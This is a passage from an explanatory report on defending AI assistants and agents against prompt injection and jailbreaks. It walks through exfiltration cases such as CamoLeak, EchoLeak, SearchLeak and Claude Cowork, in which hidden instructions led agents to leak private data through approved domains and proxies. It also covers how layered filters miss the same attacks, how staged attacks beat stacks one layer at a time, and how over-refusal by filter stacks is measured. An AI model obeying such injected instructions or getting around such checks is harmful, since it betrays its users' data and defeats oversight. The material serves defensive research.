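These campaigns targeted real people, though Cloudflare does not estimate how many gave up their passwords. Cloudflare added detection rules to its own email product, including models trained on messages that contain wrapped links, but it reports no change to the wrapping services. Blocking every wrapped link would be impractical because the legitimate mail of protected organizations contains many of them. Wrapping still has the advantage that the vendor can disable a link after people have received it. Some of the links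 Cloudflare examined no longer worked.

### GitHub's image proxy

A web address can carry data as well as a destination. When a browser loads an image, it sends the full address to a server, which usually records it. An attacker who can make an AI assistant put a secret into an image's address can therefore read the secret in the server's log.

Developers often respond by restricting where images may come from. In *GitHub Copilot Chat*, Willison describes GitHub making this change to its coding assistant in the VS Code editor, after similar leaks in ChatGPT, Google Bard and three other products.

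The version of Copilot Chat on GitHub's website had a similar rule that let browsers load images only from domains GitHub owned. GitHub ran a proxy called Camo so that project pages could still show outside images. Camo fetched each image and served it from a GitHub domain, but it accepted an address only if it carried a cryptographic signature proving that GitHub had generated it. An attacker could not make up a new address containing stolen data, because it would have no valid signature.

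Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes how one of the company's researchers defeated this arrangement in June 2025. The researcher hid instructions in the description of a proposed code change, and Copilot followed them when another user asked about the change. Copilot works with that user's permissions, so it could read the user's private projects. The attack sent the data out using only addresses that GitHub had signed. A signature proves who made an address but not why a browser is requesting it, so a series of valid requests can still convey information to whoever runs the server behind the proxy. Camo checked each request separately and accepted it as valid, and the browser allowed the requests because they went to GitHub's domain.

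Without the proxy, the rule on image sources would have blocked every outside image. The attack depended on the proxy, which was a safeguard, so it counts as laundering by the proxy but only as evasion of the rule.

In the demonstration, the researcher extracted the description of an unpublished security flaw from a private project. Legit Security reports no thefts from real users. By August 14, 2025, GitHub had closed the leak by turning off all images in Copilot Chat.

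### EchoLeak and the relays on Microsoft's list

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their organization's email, files and chats. Outsiders cannot use it, but they can send an employee an email, which Copilot may retrieve along with internal documents. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how researchers at Aim Labs used one email to make Copilot leak whatever confidential material was in its context. The victim only had to ask Copilot a question. The attack got past four safeguards in turn.

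| Safeguard | Rule | What satisfied it | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Block email that gives instructions to an AI | The email addressed its human recipient and never mentioned AI | Copilot read it alongside internal documents |
| Link removal | Delete outside links from Copilot's answer | The filter missed some ways of writing a link | The chat window treated what remained as safe to display |
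| Image allow-list | Load images only from approved domains | A Microsoft service on the list would fetch an outside address on request | The browser treated the approved domain as the final destination |
| Source references | Name the documents behind an answer | The email asked its reader not to mention it | The user had no sign that an outside email was involved |

Copilot also had to retrieve the email, so the researchers wrote it to cover several routine office subjects and match many different questions. Retrieval acts as a relevance filter, and text written to fit the task passes it.

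The first relay Aim Labs found, in SharePoint, worked only if the victim accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. It later found one in Teams that needed no action by the victim. This part of the attack is evasion because the relays were ordinary services. Without an allow-list, the browser would have contacted the attacker's server directly.

According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both made it public on June 11. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. The EchoLeak attack was a demonstration, and other researchers had already shown leaks in released products, so Reddy and Gujral go too far when they call it the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to steal data from a production system and describe earlier attacks as largely theoretical. Ravia makes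 the narrower claim that earlier attacks needed the user to point the chatbot at malicious material, or limited what an attacker could take.

As part of the fix, Copilot began stripping the overlooked link format and embedded images from outside content. Reddy and Gujral add that Microsoft reportedly introduced options to stop Copilot from accessing outside messages in some contexts, which means Copilot may miss relevant mail.

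Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack on the enterprise search version of Copilot that used another approved service, Bing, as the relay. Bing's image search fetches any address a visitor supplies, and Bing's servers are not bound by the list in the victim's browser. The list that Ravia published in 2025 has 29 distinct entries, 11 of which approve every subdomain of a site. Bing was already on it, so the EchoLeak repair evidently did not remove every relay.

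SearchLeak required one click on a link to a genuine Microsoft address, so tools that judge links by domain would not block it. It also bypassed a safeguard that turned any image in Copilot's answer into harmless text, because the browser loaded images as they appeared and the safeguard ran only after Copilot had finished writing. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and patched it. Varonis demonstrated the attack and reports no victims.

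### Agents with approved destinations

An agent that runs code can send data out without a browser, so developers also restrict which domains it can contact. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for everyday office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the user's own. Willison (2026) explains in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that the agent can reach only listed domains by default, which is meant to stop injections from stealing data. The list included Anthropic's API, the interface programs use to access the company's services.

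Two days after Cowork's release in January 2026, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed how a network allowlist could fail. In the demonstration, a user gave the agent a folder of real estate files and a document with hidden instructions. The agent then uploaded a loan estimate to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network rule allowed the upload because Anthropic was on the list, and the file service accepted it because the account's key was valid. Neither checked whether the account belonged to the user. PromptArmor used a small Claude model, but also got the stronger Opus 4.5 to leak customer records the same way.

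Anthropic already knew of the route because Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* had described it in Claude's code execution environment in October 2025. Anthropic at first closed that report, then confirmed on October 30 that its reporting program covered such flaws. According to InfoQ (2026), the company later added a proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine that accepts only the credential issued for that session. An upload with anyone else's key now fails, even though the domain is still on the list.

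A fix in one product does not necessarily protect the others. In *Claudy Day*, Luz (2026) used the same upload route to take data from a user's past conversations on Claude.ai. Luz also found that Anthropic's claude.com site forwarded visitors to any address named in a link. Google checks the links in search ads by hostname, so an attacker could buy an ad that displayed a claude.com address but led to another site. As of the report's last update, in May 2026, Anthropic had fixed the injection and was working on the other two flaws. Oasis Security's *Hijacking Claude Desktop Through the claude:// URL Scheme* reuses the upload route in another Claude product and notes that Anthropic has since dealt with the misleading ads.

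An allow-list can also govern who may give an agent instructions. Claude's extension for the Chrome browser accepted prompts from any subdomain of claude.ai. One subdomain hosted an outside company's CAPTCHA, a test that keeps out automated visitors. The security firm Koi found that an old version of the CAPTCHA was still online and had a flaw that let any website run its own script on that subdomain. The extension then treated the website's instructions as the user's. The attack's route was a security service, although the flaw was in the service's code and not its filtering. Koi reported the problem in December 2025, and three weeks later Anthropic limited the extension to the exact address claude.ai. The CAPTCHA company fixed its flaw in February. Koi describes a demonstration, and there are no known victims among the extension's more than 3 million users.

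Even permission to read an approved site can be enough to leak data. A Miggo advisory describes a 2026 flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which could fetch files from Hugging Face without asking the user. Hugging Face counts downloads, so a pattern of fetches could carry information to someone watching the counts. Anthropic has fixed this in an update. Google's coding tool Antigravity had a more obvious hole. Willison notes that its default list of approved sites included a public site built to record incoming requests for anyone who sets up a page there.

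### Approving an action, an account and a data flow

All these rules approved a domain when the developer meant to approve something narrower. The Cowork rule was meant to let the agent use Anthropic's services on the user's behalf, but in effect it let the agent use them on anyone's behalf. A more precise rule would name the action, the account and the data, for example "upload this report to the user's own storage".

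Some of the repairs fix only part of the problem. The Chrome extension now requires an exact address, and Cowork's proxy ties requests to the user's session. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a rule for addresses that an agent loads automatically. A separate program, with no access to users' conversations, collects addresses from the public web. The agent may load an address if that exact address is in the collection, because it is then unlikely to contain a user's secret. Otherwise the agent has to try another site or show the user a warning. This would stop attacks that write a secret into a new address, including those that use a relay on a trusted domain.

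OpenAI claims only that the rule prevents quiet leaks through the address itself. An agent could still leak a little through its choice of which public addresses to load, as CamoLeak did with signed images. If an attacker can observe requests to $N$ approved addresses, then $k$ requests reveal at most

$$k\log_2 N$$

bits, leaving aside what their timing might reveal. With 1,000 such addresses and a limit of 20 requests, that is about 200 bits, or 25 characters of plain text. This could be a password, but not a contract. A limit on automatic requests is therefore a useful addition to a list of exact addresses.

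Checking the data itself covers more routes than checking its destination. OpenAI also describes a check for requests that would send a third party something the assistant learned in the conversation. When it finds one, the system either blocks the request or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. System-level defenses that track data flow can enforce similar rules without asking the user. The simplest protection, where the task allows it, is to keep the data away from the agent. Anthropic points out that credentials that never enter the agent's isolated environment cannot leak from it.

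Precise rules take more work to maintain. Anyone properly reviewing the 29 entries on Microsoft's list would have to find every function on those domains that can fetch or forward outside material. The review would go out of date whenever a team behind one of the domains added a feature. A team that runs an image search has no particular reason to know that an AI assistant's security depends on it.

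These defenses also block some legitimate uses. An employee with two Anthropic accounts might have a good reason to move a file from one to the other, which a rule tied to the session would prevent. A private link to a shared document won't be in a public index, so an agent that follows OpenAI's rule has to stop and warn the user, even if a colleague sent the link.

If an agent opens 200 links a week and 5% of them are not in the index, the user sees about 520 warnings a year, nearly all of them about harmless links. OpenAI objects to strict lists of trusted sites because frequent warnings can teach people to click through without reading. Its own rule reduces warnings only to the extent that the index covers the pages people use.

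## What layered defenses gain and where they fail together

Because any single filter can fail, developers usually combine several. A typical service screens the user's request, relies on a model trained to refuse harmful requests, and then screens the answer. If three filters each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, only 0.1% of attacks get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If all three miss the same attacks, 10% get through, the same as with one filter.

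Layered filters can miss the same attacks for several reasons. Filters that apply the same criterion share its weaknesses, so an injection worded as office business can get past any number of classifiers that look for commands. Filters trained on the same public attack collections have similar gaps, even when different companies built them. Multiplying the filters' miss rates also treats attacks as random draws, but an attacker who optimizes one text against the whole system searches for inputs that every layer misses.

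### How much the misses overlap

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the share of attacks that get past two filters reading the same input:

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two filters' miss rates, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. If each filter misses 10% of attacks, both miss the same attack 1% of the time when $\rho$ is 0, 5.5% when it is 0.5, and 10% when it is 1. A second filter still helps at any correlation below 1, but when the correlation is positive, it helps less than multiplying the two miss rates would suggest.

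Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often filters that check an agent's proposed actions miss the same dangerous ones. The test set had 560 actions that a filter ought to block, such as deleting a production database. Yang compared a set of 174 fixed text patterns with four language models acting as judges. Two of the judges, both Claude models, each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their misses were independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both, but 5.2% did, a correlation of about 0.43. The fixed patterns missed 13.4%, but only 1.3% got past both the patterns and one of those judges, close to the 1.4% expected from independent misses.

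Adding judges reduced misses only slowly. All four judges together missed 19 of the 560, counting referrals to a human reviewer as misses. If the judges had missed at the same individual rates but independently of one another, the expected number would have been less than one. Adding the fixed patterns reduced the 19 to 2. Misses overlapped about as much between judges from different companies as between judges from the same company, at least where Yang had good records of which model had answered.

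Some of the overlap arises because certain actions are hard for any judge to recognize. Yang estimates that share at 32% to 62%, depending on how the difficulty is measured. An important limit of the results is that nobody was attacking the filters. An attacker who knew the patterns could write an action that matched none of them. Even without an attacker, the patterns missed 53% of dangerous actions in a group of cloud-computing tasks they did not cover. Yang found no correlation between the patterns and the judges, but the data were too sparse to establish independence.

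Alotaibi and Ahmed tested safeguards against an attacker who knew about each defense and searched for fluent jailbreaks against it. They put seven safeguards around a small chat model, Vicuna-7B: a perplexity filter, a statistic for odd tokens, a separate safety classifier, two detectors that read the model's internal state, a cautionary prompt, and a method that queries the model with several scrambled copies of the request. With no safeguard, the attack succeeded 74% of the time. Only the safety classifier cut this substantially, to 3%. The scrambled copies cut it to 65%, and the other five safeguards, tested one at a time, made no clear difference.

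Layers also add false positives, because each filter can block a harmless request by itself. Three filters with independent false positive rates of 1% would together block about 3% of harmless requests. To keep the total at 1%, the operator has to hold each filter to about 0.33%. In the earlier bell-curve example for classifier thresholds, one filter with a 1% false positive rate misses 25% of attacks. Three independent filters at 0.33% would each miss 39% and together miss 5.8%, compared with 1.6% if each filter stayed at 1%.

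### Attacking layers one at a time

Extra layers can also make an attacker search for longer. Suppose a random variation of a text has one chance in 1,000 of passing each of two layers. An attacker who can tell which layer blocked each attempt needs about 1,000 attempts to pass one layer, keeps what worked, and needs about 1,000 more to pass the other, for a total of about 2,000. An attacker who sees only that the request failed has to pass both layers at once, which may take a million attempts. With $k$ layers that take $N$ attempts each, the totals are $kN$ and $N^k$.

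The figure of a million attempts is an upper limit because it assumes the layers fail independently. In Yang's test, a dangerous action that got past one of the two Claude judges got past the other about half the time. With that much overlap, an attacker would need only about 2,000 attempts, even without knowing which layer blocked each failed attempt.

In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), from the research organization FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute, built and attacked a pipeline with an input filter, a chat model and an output filter. They set the thresholds so that the pipeline refused 15% of harmless requests, far more than most services could accept. On a set of clearly harmful requests, ordinary attacks succeeded 0% of the time against the best version. A staged attack, in which the attacker targeted the layers in turn and could see which one had blocked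 an attempt, succeeded on 71% of the requests. An attack prepared on a different pipeline succeeded on 33%.

Both figures slightly overstate the attacker's success. The 71% comes from the best of four versions of the attack, and a request counted as a success if any of 40 rewordings worked. For the 33%, the team saved time by testing attack texts on the target's individual filters before choosing which to transfer, which an outsider might not be able to do. The team also expects the transferred attack to fail against an output filter that reads the answer as the model writes it, as some commercial services do. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025), the team's summary for general readers, adds that commercial filters are probably larger and trained on more data.

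The researchers recommend hiding which layer blocked a request. When they wrote, Anthropic's interface for Claude Opus 4 disclosed this, and an attacker could infer it for GPT-5. Refusals should look the same whether a filter or the main model blocked the request. The developer can do this by having the main model write every refusal. A quick refusal can also reveal that an early layer blocked the request, so the system should run every request through all the stages even after one has flagged it. Only blocked requests require extra computation, so the added computation should be modest in ordinary use.

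Preventing transferred attacks is harder. McKenzie and colleagues advise developers to keep their filter models and close relatives out of public releases and public moderation services. Training a filter on private data, or starting from a private model, should also make it less similar to the models an attacker can practice on. However, attackers can still see whether a request got through, and Boundary Point Jailbreaking needed only that one bit of information per query.

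### Layers that limit actions

The layers discussed so far all judge text. A system-level defense instead limits what an agent may do, so rewording an injection helps an attacker much less. CaMeL, the best-known example, uses two language models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a planning model that writes a program fixing which tools the agent will call and in what order, and a quarantined model that reads untrusted data but cannot change that program.

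Suppose a user asks an agent to send a report to their accountant. The planning model writes the steps from the request alone: find the accountant's address, attach the report, and send it. An instruction hidden in the report cannot add a step, because the planning model never reads the report. The instruction might still corrupt a value that the quarantined model extracts. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and checks it against a policy before each tool call. The policy could block sending anything to an address that came from the report.

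Three other systems take related approaches. Progent has a language model write rules for which tool calls are permitted and update them during the task, and an ordinary program enforces the rules. DRIFT has a language model plan the agent's steps and check whether each new action follows the plan. ROPE tracks the origin of sensitive details, such as a payee's account number, and blocks a tool call if those details come from untrusted content.

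Ma and colleagues tested all four with AutoDojo's adaptive attacker. The table compares them with text filters on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, in percent.

| Defense | Legitimate tasks completed, no attack | Static attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7 | 58.6 | 52.4 |
| PIGuard (filter) | 43.9 | 0.0 | 28.0 |
| ProtectAI (filter) | 47.4 | 7.2 | 15.4 |
| DataFilter (filter) | 64.9 | 12.6 | 33.4 |
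| Progent | 63.2 | 8.2 | 7.7 |
| DRIFT | 49.1 | 2.6 | 6.4 |
| CaMeL | 26.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ROPE | 59.6 | 6.4 | 4.4 |

Adapting the attack helped much less against these systems than against the filters. DRIFT was a partial exception, as the attack's success rate at least doubled on every model. Ma and colleagues attribute this to DRIFT's use of a language model as a judge, which makes part of the system a filter. The adaptive figures for Progent and DRIFT are lower bounds because, to save money, the researchers optimized the attacks against versions with a cheaper supporting model. They then tested those attacks on the versions in the table.

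CaMeL was the most secure defense, but it usually reduced legitimate task completion the most. On DeepSeek-v4-Flash, it cut the share of legitimate tasks completed from 89.5% to 38.6%. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) reports that CaMeL's original evaluation was much more favorable, with 77% of tasks solved compared with 84% for an undefended system. That evaluation used o3, a strong reasoning model that may be better at writing a whole program in advance. But model strength can't fully explain the gap, since DeepSeek did very well without CaMeL.

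Ma and colleagues report that Progent and ROPE reduced task completion by no more than 7 percentage points, but that figure covers only their three main models. Progent reduced it by 10.6 points on DeepSeek-v4-Flash, and ROPE by 10.5 on GPT-5.4-mini. The losses rose sharply on AgentDyn, whose tasks are more open-ended. With GPT-4o-mini, the agent completed 46.7% of those tasks with no defense, 18.3% with DRIFT and 6.7% with Progent. ROPE did far better, at 43.3%, and held the success rate of adaptive attacks to 2.9%. Several of AutoDojo's researchers also designed ROPE, so an independent test would be useful. The team did not run CaMeL on AgentDyn because CaMeL needs detailed policies for each set of tools.

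Attack success is low partly because the defenses block actions that legitimate tasks also need. On tasks where the user delegates the choice of action, Progent and DRIFT often permit only tools that read data. This stops a payment requested by an attacker, but it also stops a payment required by a genuine item on a to-do list.

Limiting an agent's tools also achieves little if one tool can do almost anything. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested agents whose only tool runs shell commands, which can read files, install software or contact outside servers. Their adaptations of two defenses, CaMeL and Progent, produced no distinguishable reduction in attack success. A rule that simply permits the shell allows almost any action, so a useful policy would have to restrict the commands themselves. The result applies to the researchers' own adaptations, and versions with better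 policies might do more.

Some gaps remain even with suitable tools. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defenses for agents, notes that CaMeL depends on a trustworthy request and correct policies. If a user pastes an attacker's text into the request, the planning model reads it. Several permitted steps can also combine to cause harm, and information can leak indirectly, for example through whether a program stops with an error.

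### The adaptive evidence for limiting actions

In June 2026, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues warned in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that confidence in these systems rested on static benchmarks. Text filters had looked just as strong on such benchmarks before adaptive attackers broke them. The paper's abstract overstates the problem by describing every system as tested only this way. According to the paper's own text, Progent's designers had tried adaptive attacks and reported attack success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2%. But nobody had yet run a standard, independent adaptive test of all the systems.

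Narisetty and colleagues then tested Progent on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Their adaptive attack tried to make the language model that updates Progent's rules authorize the harmful action. Averaged over three kinds of task and three runs, the standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time with no defense and 4.2% with Progent. The adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. The agent completed 45% of its legitimate tasks under attack with no defense, but only 26% with Progent under the adaptive attack. The defended agent also needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

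This is weak evidence that Progent is robust. The study used only eight user tasks of each kind and one handwritten attack, and on one of the three kinds no attack succeeded even without a defense. The gentler wording intended for the rule-writing model may also have made the agent less likely to obey. AutoDojo has since tested more systems and models, using an attacker that revises its injections, and also found low success rates. Neither study gave the attacker the computing power and full knowledge that Nasr and colleagues used against filters, so the comparison with their 90% results is still not fair.

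Limiting an agent's actions also doesn't stop harmful text. A planted passage can misstate a company's finances, and the agent can repeat it in a summary without calling a forbidden tool. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL explicitly excludes this problem. An operator whose users act on an agent's summaries therefore also needs some way to judge content.

### Matching known secrets

One kind of text filter offers something close to a guarantee, for a narrow purpose. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (April 2026), Deep, Emmons and colleagues put three secrets, including a password-like token, in the instructions given to Gemini 2.5 Pro. An automated attacker tried to extract them, sending ten messages a round for up to 500 rounds and learning from the replies. All the defenses that relied on instructions to the model failed, after between 49 and 277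 rounds. An input filter that combined fixed patterns with a language model failed after 39 rounds.

An output filter then compared each reply with the model's instructions and blocked any that contained matching text. It let through no leaks in 15,000 attacks, half against the filter alone and half against the filter combined with the other defenses. The attacker could persuade the model to reveal a secret, but persuasion had no effect on the filter because it only compared strings. The filter had only a few known strings to find, and random strings almost never occur in a legitimate answer.

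The same method would not work for most of what filters are meant to stop, because nobody can list every sentence that would help someone make a weapon, or every way to word an injection. A model could also disguise a secret by translating it into a code, putting spaces between the characters, or revealing one character in each reply. The filter could undo some common encodings before checking for the secret, but an attacker can ask for others.

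A model can leak a secret without writing any part of it. If it truthfully answers yes-or-no questions about an eight-character password made of random letters and digits, 48 well-chosen questions are enough to identify the password, and no single answer contains any of its text for a filter to match.

The finding of zero leaks is weaker evidence than it looks because Deep and colleagues counted leaks by searching replies for exact text from the instructions, and the filter blocked replies by the same kind of search. They acknowledge that an encoded secret would have escaped both. The other defenses also performed slightly better than the results suggest. Without the output filter, they together let through 23 leaks in 5,000 attacks, but even the worst leak scored too low to contain a complete secret. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and the paper recommends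 the company's product.

Exact matching is still worth using for passwords and access keys because it takes little compute and produces few false positives. Keeping the secret away from the model is better still, and Deep and colleagues recommend having a separate service hold the key and perform the sensitive operation.

### Rules for combining layers

The evidence supports choosing layers whose criteria differ in kind. Yang formed every team of three judges from a set of four and counted the dangerous actions that an added layer caught after all three judges had missed them. Over the four teams, the fixed patterns caught 86 in total and a fourth judge caught 22. A layer that differs in kind can still add little. A crude list of 50 patterns caught only 9, because it missed 86% of all dangerous actions. Improving a layer's individual score may not help the team. Extra rules for cloud services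 cut the fixed patterns' misses by a fifth but caught nothing that any team of three judges had missed.

Later layers should not trust content more for having passed a filter. The perplexity filter in Alotaibi and Ahmed's test blocked every prompt with a known gibberish string but none of the fluent attacks, so passing it was no evidence that a prompt wasn't a fluent attack. The phishing campaigns that used security companies' wrapped links show how attackers can exploit people and programs that treat a safeguard's mark as approval. Under ROPE, by contrast, an account number from an outside bill stays untrusted however many filters the bill has passed.

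If a layer rewrites text, the system should keep the original and a record of its source. Detectors should read both versions, because a rewrite can remove signs of an attack or, as in the electronic-lock example, create the harmful text. The agent should see only the rewritten version, or the rewriting achieves nothing. Support for this rule is still mostly theoretical, but keeping a copy adds little overhead.

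Monitoring across requests matters because attackers rarely stop after one failure. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tests, where injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Detecting the attack and stopping it after ten attempts rather than a hundred would roughly halve the attacker's chance of success. Monitoring helps less against a transferred attack, because the attacker in the *STACK* experiment did the long search elsewhere and needed only 40 rewordings of each request on the target.

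Operators also need to decide in advance what happens when a layer reaches no verdict. A system can fail open or closed when a check times out, and a similar choice arises when a filter refers a case to a person. GPT-5.5, one of Yang's judges, referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions for review. Its miss rate is 1.4% if reviewers stop all of those actions and 9.8% if all of them go ahead. Counting referrals as successes makes sense only where reviewers have the time and information to handle them. Asking the user instead brings back the problem of people approving warnings without reading them.

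Finally, developers should test the assembled system against attackers who adapt to all of it. Alotaibi and Ahmed used separate measurements to estimate how their seven safeguards would perform together, then measured the complete stack. In every comparison precise enough to show a difference, more attacks got through than they had estimated. The stack also wrongly refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with the 60% implied by the separate measurements. The safety classifier let through 3% of attacks from one method but 19% from another, in which a language model rewrote its own prompts with a thirtieth of the search budget. Testing only the first method would therefore have underestimated the risk by a factor of six.

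## How much to disclose about a defense

A developer who tests a stack of filters must decide how much to tell the testers about it, and then how much to tell everyone else. A similar question arose in cryptography, and in 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. The modern form of this rule, called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key.

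Nasr and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs's principle when they assume that attackers know how a defense works. Under that principle, a designer may keep a design secret but should still plan for an attacker who has it.

### What a filter has for a key

An attacker who gets 127 bits of a modern cipher's 128-bit key right still sees gibberish and can't tell which bit is wrong. If the key leaks, the owner can easily replace it and keep the same cipher.

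None of a learned filter's secrets works like a cryptographic key. The weights come closest, but replacing them means retraining the filter, and the new version will probably share many of the old one's blind spots if the training data stay the same. A near copy of the filter is also useful to an attacker, because text that fools one filter often fools a similar one. An attacker who can query the filter learns a little about its weights from each result.

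The threshold is easy to change but has few useful values. With 1,024 distinguishable settings, it would be a ten-bit key, and an attacker may not need to know the threshold, since a text with a very low score passes at any reasonable setting. Known-answer detection uses a random key, but an attacker who doesn't know the key can still write an injection that gets the model to return it.

Other parts of an AI system can have real keys. For example, Claude Cowork's proxy accepts only the credential issued for the current session. Such a key controls access, but it can't help a filter recognize harmful text.

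Keeping a filter's details secret mostly delays attackers, so it helps most when the developer can change those details often. Suppose an attacker needs ten days to find a bypass without inside information and two days with it, and that each retraining of the filter breaks the bypass. If the developer retrains every 30 days, secrecy cuts the filter's exposure in each cycle from 28 days to 20, a 29% reduction. If the developer retrains every 12 days, secrecy cuts it from 10 days to 2, an 80% reduction.

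### What there is to disclose

A developer can disclose some facts about a filter and withhold others. The table compares what each disclosure offers to different groups.

| Disclosure | Attackers | Other defenders | Users | The public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General design | Fewer kinds of attack to try | A method to examine and reuse | Little | A basis for judging the approach |
| Written policy | The location of the limits | A standard to compare with their own | Notice of what the service refuses | A promise to hold the developer to |
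| Model weights | Unlimited practice in private | A filter to test, repair and run | Little directly | Tests by independent researchers |
| Thresholds | Little alone, more with the weights | Guidance for setting their own | Little | The tradeoff the developer chose |
| Verdict on each request | Up to one bit per attempt | Little | Knowledge that a filter stopped the request | Material for outside audits |
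| Component that blocked it | A way to beat the layers one at a time | Faster diagnosis of false alarms | A hint about what went wrong | Almost nothing |
| Test results | A guide to the weakest products | Evidence about what works | Help in choosing a service | A check on safety claims |

The verdict is the hardest of these to withhold, because a user who gets no answer knows that something blocked the request. A developer could disguise the block as a vague answer, but a legitimate user would then get poor help without knowing why.

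Releasing a filter's weights greatly helps both defenders and attackers. Small developers rely on free filters such as PIGuard and Llama Guard, and researchers can examine them closely, but attackers can also practice on them. A developer can avoid some of this tradeoff by releasing one filter for general use and guarding its model's most dangerous capabilities with a private filter built from different data.

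### Success without inside information

Attackers can often succeed without knowing which defense they face. The automated attacker in Ma and colleagues' AutoDojo never identified the defense, but it tested its injections on an agent running the real defense, which let it adapt them to that defense anyway.

Attackers also share techniques. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe research that one of them worked on. The researchers combined simple techniques that were already public and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models.

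Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies give human testers the details of every defense in the system. They advise academic researchers to release their code, make their defenses easy for people to try, and spend some time attacking their own designs by hand. They reason that a test can never prove a defense robust, only fail to break it. That failure is weaker evidence of robustness when the testers had to guess how the defense worked.

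According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, Britain's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent with deep, non-public access to them, including the written reasoning of a safety monitor. The testers found more than a dozen vulnerabilities, which led OpenAI to fix its products and change how it trained its classifiers. The summary attributes these results to the access, live signals from the classifiers, and a long collaboration. It is hard to tell how much the access contributed without a second team working from less information for comparison.

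OpenAI benefited from the tests without having to publish any of these details. Confidential access gives a developer much of the security benefit of openness at little risk. Its weakness is that the company controls who can test the defense. The institute describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. Public disclosure allows researchers to test a defense without an invitation.

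### Details worth withholding

The best detail to keep secret is which component blocked a request. It helps attackers considerably, the public learns almost nothing from it, and a developer can still share it with chosen testers. McKenzie and colleagues advise hiding it and restricting access to the filter models, since attackers can practice on a closely related model.

Researchers who discover an attack also have to decide how much to disclose. In Boundary Point Jailbreaking, Davies and colleagues described the main idea but withheld the code, the strings that worked against Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems, and several improvements that made the search faster and more stable. They watched experienced research engineers try to build the attack from the public paper, and concluded that building it would take substantial further research. They don't report how many engineers took part or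 how long they spent, so this is only rough support for withholding the details.

They gave several reasons for publishing at all. The attack exploits a general property of classifiers, so the companies could not remove it with a single patch and other developers needed to know about it. Skilled attackers were probably already exploring similar methods. The paper also points to monitoring requests in batches as a defense.

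The companies had at least six weeks' notice. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the traditional cybersecurity embargo as a few months, after which the researcher may publish. Six weeks is rather short by that standard, and both companies were still working on mitigations when the paper came out. But a longer embargo makes the most sense when a complete fix is coming, and Davies and colleagues doubted that a filter judging one conversation at a time could ever provide one.

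### Estimating what the information is worth

Two experiments suggest how much attackers gain from information about a defense. Against MELON, which reruns an agent with the user's request hidden, an automated search succeeded 76% of the time without a description of the defense and 95% with one. Against the pipeline in *STACK*, an attack prepared on a different pipeline succeeded on 33% of harmful requests, and an attack that could see which layer had blocked each attempt succeeded on 71%.

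If these results are taken at face value, secrecy prevented a fifth of the successful attacks on MELON and about half of those on the pipeline. Either reduction would help a bank that faces thousands of small frauds, but an attack success rate of 33% would still be unsafe for a developer trying to prevent a single catastrophe.

The same figures give a break-even point for publishing. If publishing MELON's design raises the attack success rate from 76% to 95%, the developer is still better off if outside testers' reports let it cut the higher rate by more than a fifth. For the pipeline, the reports would have to let the developer cut the rate by more than half.

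The MELON estimate is the better controlled of the two because both tests used the same search and agent model. However, it comes from one model, and it probably overstates the value of secrecy for an ordinary classifier. MELON depends on the attacker not knowing about the substitute request, so describing the method helps an attacker more than describing most filters would.

The two *STACK* attacks differed in much more than what the attacker could see. In the more successful one, the attacker practiced on the target itself and used 507 hours of computing on H100 chips, including trial runs. In the other, the attacker practiced on a stand-in, with full access to its scores, and used 15 hours. The gap of 38 percentage points therefore combines the effects of the layer information, practice on the real target, and 34 times as much computing. To measure the effect of the layer information alone,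 an experimenter would have to run the same search on the same pipeline with and without that information.

Hiding the layer could also lead attackers to prepare their attacks elsewhere, where a monitoring system is less likely to detect them. Hiding it therefore works best if the developer also keeps closely related filters private.

Secrecy can also make an attack easier to notice, because the attacker may need many more queries. Boundary Point Jailbreaking still succeeded without access to scores, but only after hundreds of thousands of queries.

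### The cost of unexplained refusals

If every refusal looks the same, legitimate users lose useful information. A toxicologist whose question trips a filter can't tell whether to reword it, apply for special access or give up. If an attacker has planted a phrase in someone's prompt template to trigger the filter, the victim sees the service refuse everything and has no clue why. McKenzie and colleagues did not measure how their advice would affect legitimate users, so nobody can yet say precisely how much those users would lose.

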